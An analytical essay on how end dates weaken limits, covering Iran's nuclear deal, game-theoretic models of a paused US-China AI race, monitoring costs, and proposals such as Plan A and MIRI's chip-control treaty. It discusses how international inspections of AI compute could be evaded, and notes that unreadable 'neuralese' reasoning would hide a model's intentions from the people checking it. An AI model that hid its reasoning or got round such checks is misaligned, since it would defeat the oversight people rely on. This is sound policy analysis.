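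Defenders of the agreement answered that in 2015 Iran was already two to three months from having enough material for a weapon. They said the agreement would keep it a year away for a decade, let inspectors learn far more about the programme, and give governments time to negotiate a further agreement.

Supporters and critics of the agreement could accept the same figures for breakout time. They disagreed about what would have happened by 2031 without the agreement, and about whether Iran would still want a weapon by then. The critics had a strong point that fifteen years of centrifuge research could leave Iran closer to a bomb than it had been at the start. But they also needed to show that Iran would have advanced more slowly without the agreement, and it had already installed about 19,000 centrifuges despite years of sanctions.

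### Withdrawal and expansion in steps

Before sanctions relief started in January 2016, Iran eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then started breaking them one at a time, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records.

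In July 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In 2021 it began enriching to 20% in January, stopped carrying out any of its commitments in February, and began enriching to 60% in April.

The limits on enrichment therefore never reached their end dates. Iran abandoned them after another party withdrew, and by January 2026, when the centrifuge limit was due to end, its main enrichment plants were in ruins. The case is good evidence of how fast a restricted programme can rebuild, but not of what Iran would have done if the limits had expired as planned.

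The next table gives the IAEA's figures for Iran's enriched uranium. The permitted stock was about 203 kg.

| Date | Total stock | Highest level | Stock at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 174 kg | 3.67% | None |
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | 20% | None |
| February 2024 | 5,526 kg | 60% | 122 kg |
| 17 May 2025 | 9,248 kg | 60% | 409 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 60% | 441 kg |

Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew 17-fold in the first 21 months. The stock at 60% mattered more for breakout, because Iran would need only about 42 kg of it for one weapon. In June 2025 it held enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Finishing the material for one weapon would have taken about 110 units of enrichment work, which even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed by the agreement could have done in nine days. In the four weeks before the war, Iran added 32 kg at 60%, three-quarters of what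 it would need for another weapon.

Iran seems to have set this pace for political reasons. It announced most steps in advance and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief. A government that wanted a weapon as soon as possible would probably have moved faster, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast Iran could have rebuilt.

### Advanced centrifuges

The agreement allowed Iran to test several advanced centrifuges with uranium on a small scale, as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium. Iran also kept the surplus machines from its main plant at Natanz in IAEA-monitored storage. They included about a thousand IR-2m centrifuges, each several times as powerful as an IR-1.

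Once Iran stopped observing the limits, it could use both the stored machines and the research. By February 2021, it was enriching with 348 IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant. According to the IAEA, Iran's three declared enrichment plants held 125 cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges before the attacks of June 2025, including the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 models. At Fordow, Iran had used as many as 870 IR-6s in five cascades. If an IR-6 does five times the work of an IR-1, which is a fairly cautious assumption, those 870 machines could do 86% as much as the 5,060 IR-1s that the agreement allowed.

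It is hard to tell how much of this speed came from the permitted research. Iran had developed all three advanced models before 2015, and from September 2019 it ignored the restrictions on testing them. Still, the tests let its engineers keep their skills and find faults while the limits were in force, so they could expand with machines they already knew how to run. Shipping out uranium had set Iran back by an amount inspectors could measure, but nothing in the agreement reversed what its engineers had learned or stopped them from learning more.

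The IAEA has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and in June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the agreement. The agency says it will never be able to work out how many centrifuges Iran made in the meantime.

### The automatic return of sanctions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the agreement and suspended earlier UN sanctions on Iran. It also included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old resolutions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China could therefore veto new sanctions on Iran but couldn't use their vetoes to stop the old ones from returning.

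The procedure gave the parties no comparable way to penalize the United States for withdrawing. In 2020 the United States tried to use the procedure against Iran, but most Security Council members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement.

Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day count on 28 August, early enough to finish before the deadline. They offered to postpone the deadline by six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No deal followed, and the sanctions returned in late September. This is the only scheduled expiry in the agreement that clearly influenced events, because it pushed the three governments to use snapback while they still could.

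The restored resolutions are stricter than the agreement was. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the three governments and the United States, notes that the resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran rejects the resolutions as illegitimate. It was already refusing to let inspectors into most of its nuclear facilities, so nobody could check whether it complied.

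### The strikes and the position in late 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the strikes had badly damaged the underground plants at Natanz and the one at Fordow. The strikes also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. The day before the attacks began, Iran had told the IAEA that it planned to replace the IR-1 centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow with IR-6s and to open a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan.

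Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the arrangement void in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. During direct talks in Switzerland in June, US Vice President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, as reported in The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026). By mid-November, inspectors still had not been allowed into the bombed sites.

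The IAEA therefore can't say how much uranium survived or where it is. It believes more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be enough for four weapons. If Iran recovered the uranium and had one working cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, it could finish enriching the material for one weapon in under two months. Destroying most of a country's centrifuges doesn't restore a year's warning if the country keeps uranium that has already had 98% of the enrichment work done.

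It is not known whether Iran has such a cascade. In February 2026 the IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not establish its purpose (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The agency also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). There is no public evidence that Iran has resumed enrichment, but this is weak reassurance given the lack of inspections.

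In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision. Iranian officials now say inspectors can return only as part of a wider political settlement. The enrichment limit in such a settlement is also uncertain, because Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported in October that it was unclear whether the United States still insisted on no enrichment at all.

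On 22 November Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no agreement, according to 1news.az's *Vance and Qatar's prime minister discussed resuming U.S.-Iran talks*. Iran had not answered Vance's offer of talks. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said this was because Vance had already signed one agreement and Trump had torn it up, in an interview relayed by TASS's *Iranian official reveals why Tehran did not respond to Vance’s proposal*.

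## How a feared or approaching end weakens an agreement

Iran's enrichment limits broke down because the United States left the agreement, years before most of the limits were due to expire. But an end date can also weaken an agreement that nobody has left. If each party complies with a limit mainly to keep the other complying, neither has much reason to continue once the end is close.

### The last-date argument

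Suppose two countries agree to stop advancing their AI for five years. Each year, each country decides in secret whether to comply or break out, and at the end of the year it learns what the other did. The table shows each country's payoffs for one year, taken from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*.

| | B complies | B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 2.5 each | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A breaks out | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | 1.0 each |

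This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer mutual compliance to a race, but in any single year, each does better by breaking out of the agreement, whatever the other does. According to E-International Relations, the RAND research institute first studied such games because of their implications for the nuclear arms race.

Only the prospect of losses in later years can deter the countries from breaking out. If A breaks out in the first year, it gains 0.7 once, but B races from then on and A loses 1.5 in each of the four remaining years. In the fifth year there are no later losses to fear, so both countries break out. Both can foresee this in the fourth year, and since complying then would not prevent the race in the fifth, they break out in the fourth too. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first years. The agreement therefore collapses in the first year, and each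 country gets 5 over the five years instead of 12.5.

The argument depends on both countries being certain of the last date. Suppose instead that the agreement has a probability *q* of surviving from each year to the next. It will then last 1/(1 − *q*) years on average. Each year of mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more than a year of racing, while a breakout is worth 2.2 more, but only once. Complying pays if

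1.5 / (1 − *q*) ≥ 2.2

which is true when *q* is at least 32%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have a 93% chance of surviving each one. In this game, a vague fear that the agreement will fail does much less damage than certainty about when it will end.

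The prospect of renewal has a similar effect. Suppose the countries can renew the agreement for five years at a time, but never after a breakout. A 9% chance of renewal at the end of each term is then enough to make complying worthwhile even in the fifth year, because a new term is worth 7.5 more than five years of racing.

A country may also want to protect its reputation. If it would lose more than 0.7 in other negotiations by breaking out, it will comply in the last year, and the chain of reasoning never starts. Doubt about the other side can also help. Suppose A thinks B will either comply for as long as A does or break out immediately. A can then comply until the last year and break out then. With five years left, this is better for A than breaking out at once if A sees more than about a 6% chance that B will comply for as long as A does. With two years left, the chance has to exceed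 21%. On this reasoning, an agreement could hold for most of its term and become fragile near the end.

Slow construction makes a late breakout less rewarding. A navy that started building an illegal battleship one year before a treaty expired would gain only a year's head start on a ship that takes several years to build, and might alert its rivals.

The record of past limits fits these qualifications better than it fits the simple argument. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, but Japan, Britain and the United States laid down no battleships until 1937. Russia seems to have stayed close to New START's warhead limit in 2024, although the treaty allowed no further extension. In 2025, an approaching deadline did lead Britain, France and Germany to act early. They restored UN sanctions on Iran shortly before they lost the power to do so, but this step required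 no construction, unlike adding battleships.

In the repeated game, however, B can always respond to a breakout the following year. If a breakout gave A a permanent advantage worth 3.2 every year, complying would never be worthwhile for A, no matter how long the agreement lasted. Whether the other side has time to respond therefore matters more than the end date.

### Rearming in a crisis

Nuclear disarmament raises the same problem. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, argues in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that governments that had given up their weapons would stay ready to rebuild them quickly. He thought the useful question about a country was how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which has already made nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or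 less to make more.

In a crisis, each government would suspect that the others were about to rearm, and would hurry to do so itself. The first to finish could attack its rivals' nuclear facilities or demand that they surrender. Schelling expected governments to practise their rearmament plans and keep them ready to start immediately. He wrote that "the urge to preempt would dominate", even among governments that wanted only to defend themselves.

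The danger depends on how the time needed to rearm compares with the time needed to notice. Suppose a country needs twelve weeks to build a weapon and its rival notices after four. If the rival also needs twelve weeks, it finishes in week 16, only four weeks after the first country. If both could build a weapon in three weeks, the first would have one before its rival had begun. American negotiators applied the same idea when they designed the limits on Iran around its breakout time.

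Schelling made a related point about the First World War in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, extracted in the blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026). Europe's armies depended on railways and reserves in 1914, and once a country began to mobilise, stopping was difficult and dangerous. Preparations that a government regards as a precaution can therefore push its rival towards war.

Readiness to rearm might also deter others from rearming. Schelling suggested that disarmed countries could make it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. He also thought they "just might" agree to rearm together, up to small arsenals that inspectors could check.

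The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that Schelling overstates the urge to rearm. It argues that small numbers of nuclear weapons are not very good at defeating armies, and that governments would have to accept this before agreeing to disarm. They would also have set up a strong system for responding to violations with conventional forces. Both points make a race less likely, but the first assumes that later governments would keep the beliefs of those that signed. Japan's reversal on naval limits between 1922 and 1934 shows how much such beliefs can change.

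Schelling objected to a world with no nuclear weapons, but he thought deep cuts in the existing arsenals made sense. When two countries each have more than a thousand deployed warheads, neither can disarm the other by quickly adding a few hundred. That may be one reason the end of New START has caused no visible rush to build more. An AI agreement would be closer to Schelling's disarmed world if a lead of a few months were enough to dominate a rival, but nobody knows whether it would be.

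### A response window that shrinks

Gan combines these problems in a model of a three-year pause between two countries. The follower is six months behind the leader when both stop improving their AI, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes, the response window is the time the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up.

The follower can learn from the leader as well as do its own research. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

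F_B′ = a e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. The parameter a sets its starting speed, and it grows with compute and with the follower's capability. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader's work, which closes a share δ, about 10.6%, of the remaining gap each month. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the second term. As the gap narrows, less remains to learn and the follower has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind.

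If the follower waits a year before it cheats, its additional compute lets it catch up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The gap in capability doesn't change during the wait, because neither country advances.

Gan then asks how much monitoring an agreement needs, using the payoffs in the table above, which come from assumed stakes. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control if both comply by pausing or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8. Each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

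Monitoring must be good enough to deter. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes undiscovered for the whole window is e^(−mw). An undiscovered breakout is worth 3.2, while one that the other country discovers in time leads to a race worth 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

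2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 e^(−mw)

or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, this requires only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. It is the same percentage as in the repeated game, because the country is again comparing a gain of 2.2 from an unanswered breakout with a gain of 1.5 from cooperation.

Monitoring must also leave each country at least as well off as it would be in a race. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

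| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most that each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but inspections would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement.

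If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could accept twice as much of it, and a window of 3.45 months would be enough. Cooperation would then remain possible until month 31.8. At that point the pause would have 4.2 months left, and the follower would need at least that long to catch up. The leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it, so Gan's game would no longer apply. A fixed end date can therefore make a late breakout pointless if catching up takes longer than the time remaining, which is the reverse of the last-date argument that the final period is the most dangerous.

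If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a breakout, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. A fixed standard for inspectors would also become inadequate, because discovering a breakout within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

### How far to trust the dates

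The figure of 18.9 months describes one example and isn't a forecast. Gan's paper is a preprint, and he says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. Small changes to these values move the date considerably. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.8.

The follower's lead is also temporary. In the model's calibration, a follower that cheats undetected from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can gain something lasting from its temporary lead, for example by using its AI against the leader. If only the final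 result matters, this follower has little reason to cheat.

Other rivals could be more dangerous. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. Deterring it would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original cost. If the countries were equal in both compute and capability, any secret advance would put one of them ahead immediately, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was harmless. Cooperation would be possible until month 12.4 if a decisive lead required the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it would never be possible if six months was enough.

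ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. These estimates support Gan's assumption about the size of the gap and suggest that learning from the leader matters a great deal, but they don't confirm that it provides 81% of the follower's progress.

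The probabilities of catastrophe in the game are also much lower than those in the scenario it is based on, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader, less than continuing to wait. The follower would know this and would not fear discovery, so a race can be too dangerous to work as a threat. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, safety research makes the threat to restart believable only after 6.1 months, and monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4 months.

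In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), countries may fail to cooperate even when monitoring is affordable. If each country expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing too, so mutual suspicion can end an agreement that both would rather keep. The model leaves out false alarms, which could make this worse, and repeated renewal, which could help. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms advancing towards a dangerous threshold and found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

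### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Tom Davidson worries about a much faster breakout than Gan does. In his Forethought essay on dry tinder, he writes that a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. He bases this on accumulated compute, which he estimates would make a takeoff 600 times as fast by 2040, and on the stock of prohibited algorithms. A government that feared such a project would be tempted to start one first, as in Schelling's crisis. If the pause failed, the resulting race would also leave less time to notice and correct problems.

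The danger also grows with the number of projects that could attempt a takeoff. Suppose each had a 3% chance of trying in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would try is about 6% with two projects and 26% with ten.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would also make the United States and China more alike, which in Gan's model shortens the response window. The plan would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Davidson notes that it changes the United States' share of the world's compute from 80% to 35%, and China's from 8% to 20%. The American advantage would fall from 10:1 to less than 2:1. He fears that China would be much better placed to win a race if the agreement collapsed.

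More compute also makes verification harder. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* notes that as the total grows, inspectors must account for a larger share of it to rule out a secret project of a given size. If a dangerous project needs one unit of compute, they must account for 99% of a world total of 100 units, but 99.99% of a total of 10,000. Gan keeps the unit cost of monitoring constant, so his dates may be too late in this respect, though open research could make some monitoring cheaper.

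A commenter on a copy of the Forethought essay doubts that a year of progress could fit into a day, because some work has to be done in sequence. The resulting delays would give other governments more time to respond. But if AI researchers could avoid most of these delays, a takeoff might still be too fast for inspectors who need weeks to reach a conclusion.

Davidson says that compute accumulated during a pause ("dry tinder") matters less to people who already expect catastrophe. If a takeoff without a pause is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times as fast can hardly make things worse. Accumulated compute is a much bigger problem if the risk without a pause is only 10%, and is that low because a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff.

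In the next table, the 99% and 10% are Davidson's examples and the other risks are invented to show the effect.

| | Very high risk without a pause | Low risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 99% | 10% |
| Risk if the pause holds | 20% | 2% |
| Risk if the pause fails | 99.9% | 50% |
| Overall risk if the pause has a 50% chance of failing | 60% | 26% |
| Highest chance of failure at which a pause still reduces risk | 99% | 17% |

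*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, accepts that accumulated compute could easily leave the world in more danger than no slowdown would have. To address this, Plan A would have each side ready to destroy the other's compute if the agreement breaks down. The co-author estimates the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% with a well-run Plan A.

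The 95% chance of a great future applies only if events follow the plan, and doesn't account for the estimated 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or degrades. Even if every such failure ruined the future, Plan A would still have a 47.5% chance of a great future, more than twice the 20% chance without a slowdown. On the same assumptions, someone who put the chance without a slowdown at 90% would conclude that Plan A makes a great future less likely.

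## Rules that reduce stockpiling and rapid buildup

A government could design a cap to weaken each of the three pressures, but no single rule works against all of them, and every rule has a drawback.

| Pressure | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying before the cap | Base allowances on holdings from before anyone expected a cap | Penalises those who have grown since |
| Buying before the cap | Apply the cap on the day of its announcement | Little time to prepare for it |
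| Buying before the cap | Register all large groups of chips | Reveals commercial and military secrets |
| Building during the cap | Limit chip production and ownership as well as use | Fewer chips for ordinary services |
| Building during the cap | Prepare to destroy data centres after a violation | Huge losses if anyone does it |
| Rushing at the end | Raise the limit in steps | Restrictions last longer |
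| Rushing at the end | Tie the end to safety conditions | Disputes over whether they hold |
| Rushing at the end | Renew the cap unless a party objects | Governments are less willing to join |
| Rushing at the end | Limit the speed of development after a pause | Better AI arrives later |

### Before a cap starts

An early baseline date removes the reward for buying chips merely to raise an allowance, but it favours whichever country was ahead at the time. Suppose country A had a million AI chips two years ago and country B had 400,000, and that A now has 1.2 million and B has 900,000. If they divide a total of 1.6 million in proportion to what they own today, B's allowance is about 686,000, but it falls to about 457,000 if they use the figures from two years ago. B might well refuse to sign, so the negotiators may have to average each country's holdings over several years or let B's allowance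 grow faster.

Inspectors can't directly check how many chips a country had in the past, so an early baseline also has to rely on sales and customs records. Counting only installed, working chips would prevent countries from getting credit for giving up chips they never meant to install. Britain got this kind of credit in 1921 for giving up battlecruisers it never meant to build.

A cap that takes effect the day it is announced leaves companies no time to order more chips beforehand, although those that follow the negotiations may guess it is coming. Owners need time to list their chips and inspectors need time to visit, so governments could stop purchases and large training runs immediately and count the hardware afterwards.

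An immediate start doesn't address models that developers finish just beforehand. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let people keep using such models but would limit any further training of them to 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model. This would make a last-minute training run somewhat less valuable, because its developer could do little to improve the result.

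### How the MIRI researchers would control chips

The MIRI draft would control chips as well as limit training runs. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and house it in a facility open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

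By the same deadline, each country would submit a register of these chips with their locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't write off a chip and secretly keep it.

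The threshold of 16 chips is based on how long training takes. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations, the level where the draft starts to require approval. They would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

A register reduces stockpiling only if inspectors can find chips that a country leaves out of it. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also consider a staged count, in which countries would declare centres with more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would suit inspectors still building capacity, but it would give governments more chances to hide chips.

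After the count, monitors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could also limit annual production. Owners could then replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but nobody could build up a large surplus to use after withdrawing.

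Under the draft, members could normally buy chips from each other, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues worry in particular that a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. They could restrict the connections between chips to make permitted inference easier to distinguish from prohibited training. If they still couldn't tell the two apart, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

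These controls leave a lot of hardware in place, so a country that broke the agreement could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that starting might take a decade or more if all parties had dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them. They reject this option because it would also end existing AI services, and they are optimistic that strong inspections and enforcement can make up for the shorter warning. At first, inspections would depend on people with physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal controls inside the chips that a government couldn't tamper with.

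### Whether to expand hardware or software first

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes holding back software improvements while letting the amount of hardware grow, because it considers capability gained through more compute easier to make safe.

One of the plan's reasons is that hidden projects could use leaked algorithms, whereas inspectors can guard data centres. One of the plan's authors estimates that if companies published their research, hidden projects could use about two-thirds of the progress made in algorithms and data, but only a tenth of the progress made through more training compute. Hidden projects would therefore gain more from a slowdown in which progress came from better algorithms than from one in which it came from more compute.

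Plentiful compute also lets developers choose safer designs that are less efficient. Many current models work through problems in ordinary language, which people can read to check for signs of bad intentions. A model might be more efficient if it reasoned in long lists of numbers that nobody can read, a method researchers call "neuralese". Suppose the readable design needs ten times as much compute for the same ability. A developer with 100 times its earlier compute could use the readable design and still build a more capable model than before. With no additional compute, it would have to accept a weaker model or use the unreadable design.

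Tom Davidson, in his Forethought essay on Plan A, agrees that readable reasoning is a big advantage, but he would start instead by having governments stop the construction of data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Developers would begin with less capable models that are easy to align, and use them to work out how to make neuralese safe, a problem he argues somebody will have to solve eventually. Meanwhile, much less compute would accumulate, so there would be less available to speed up a race if the agreement failed.

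He accepts that better software would be more likely to leak than better hardware. Companies could improve their security and favour algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute. They could also design their software and chips for each other, so that a stolen program would run badly on anyone else's machines. He thinks these measures would only partly solve the problem.

Davidson's main argument is that starting with limited hardware is easier to reverse than starting by expanding it. If governments start with limited hardware and find that they can't make the new software safe, they can add data centres, though this would take a while. If they expand hardware first and find that they can't inspect it reliably, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that people had come to depend on. Since nobody yet knows how well inspection will work, Davidson would start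 with limited hardware.

This argument is persuasive for hardware, but software isn't easily reversible either. Governments can't make researchers forget an efficient algorithm, and if one leaks during the slow start, limiting large data centres will no longer be enough. Extra chips are the greater danger if the agreement collapses, while better algorithms are the greater danger if it holds and a hidden project grows, so the choice depends on which outcome is more likely. One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a hidden project will overtake the agreement, or be on track to do so, in the first ten years, compared with the estimate of about 50% for breakdown or serious degradation. These estimates make collapse the more likely failure, which favours Davidson's order unless a safeguard can deal with the extra chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he thinks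 the AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

The AI Futures Project relies on a safeguard it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If China detected an American violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same to those in Canada.

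The project expects the threat of attack to make an actual attack unnecessary. The United States couldn't defend a data centre next to China, so if the agreement collapsed, it would wreck its own equipment as it left to keep China from seizing it. If each country's centres were far from its rival, the two countries might fight over them, or one might manage to keep its own.

Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage". These chips would survive the destruction, and according to Davidson, the reserves would be divided according to each country's share of compute before the agreement. This would make joining less risky for the United States, which now has far more compute than China.

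One of his concerns is speed, since a violator could copy its models and methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. Troops might also arrive to defend the centres, and the violator might have secretly disabled the mechanism that switches off the chips. The arrangement becomes more complicated if a third power catches up. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

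But Davidson is most worried that governments wouldn't carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Plan A would also make each side's chip factories, and the robots that could build more of them, vulnerable to attack by its rival, because a violator that kept them could quickly rebuild. Davidson argues that these would by then make up most of the physical economy, so the losses would go well beyond data centres.

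The reserve makes this problem worse for China. If China responded to an American violation by destroying everything outside the reserves, the American advantage in compute would grow from less than two to one back to the original ten to one. China would give up most of its compute and end up further behind, while the United States would improve its relative position by punishing a Chinese violation. The American threat is therefore more believable than the Chinese one, and a safeguard that deters only China may not reassure China that the United States will comply.

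Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one during a five-year pause would be about 5%.

The MIRI draft contains a milder version of the same idea. Concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to destroy if a country persists in violating the agreement, and mechanisms on the chips might let the executive council disable them remotely. With fewer chips and factories, a government would also lose less by acting against a violator. A limit on production can therefore make the threat of destruction more believable and reduce what a violator could do before anyone acted.

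### Raising a limit in steps

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a limit on training compute that rises each time a stated condition is met. The agreement would have no single end date, but would end in practice when the limit became too high to restrict anyone.

Raising the limit in steps reduces an overhang only if the limit rises faster than developers' hardware grows. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations and the largest developer has enough chips for a run of 10^27, a thousand times as large. If its hardware doubles every year while the limit quadruples, the gap halves each year and closes after about ten years. If the limit only doubles each year, the gap never closes. A cap on chip production can make a gradual release finish much sooner. If the cap keeps the developer's hardware constant, a limit that quadruples each year closes the gap in five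 years.

Regulators can also stop between steps if tests of the new models go badly. But developers would still prepare for each increase, especially if they knew its date. And the limit might have to rise early because of a country outside the agreement, as warship limits did under the escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty.

### The end of textile quotas

Governments have tried gradual release in trade. From 1974, the Multifibre Arrangement let richer countries set quotas on textiles and clothing from developing countries. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995, its members agreed to end the quotas in four stages over ten years. Each stage covered a share of the importing country's 1990 import volume of these products: 16% in 1995, 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002 and the remaining 49% on 1 January 2005.

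Half the trade was supposed to be free of quotas before the last day. But the importing governments chose which products to release at each stage, and the percentages included products that had never had a quota. The United States and the European Union released mostly those products and left most of their binding quotas until the end.

James Harrigan and Geoffrey Barrows found in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (2009) that the American import prices of Chinese products that had been under binding quotas fell by 38% in 2005. Prices of other Chinese textiles and of textiles from other countries changed little, which suggests that the end of the quotas caused the drop. American imports of textiles and clothing from China rose by about 40% in value that year. Volumes grew even more in the products that had been under binding quotas, because at prices 38% lower each dollar bought about 61%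 more goods.

New limits on Chinese textiles followed within months. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a rule that let other members restrict its textile exports until the end of 2008. The United States used this rule from May 2005 to limit products such as cotton trousers and shirts, and in November it agreed with China on wider limits for 2006 to 2008. The European Union agreed on limits with China in June 2005. European retailers rushed to import their orders, several of the new quotas filled within weeks, and by late August about 80 million garments were stuck at European ports.

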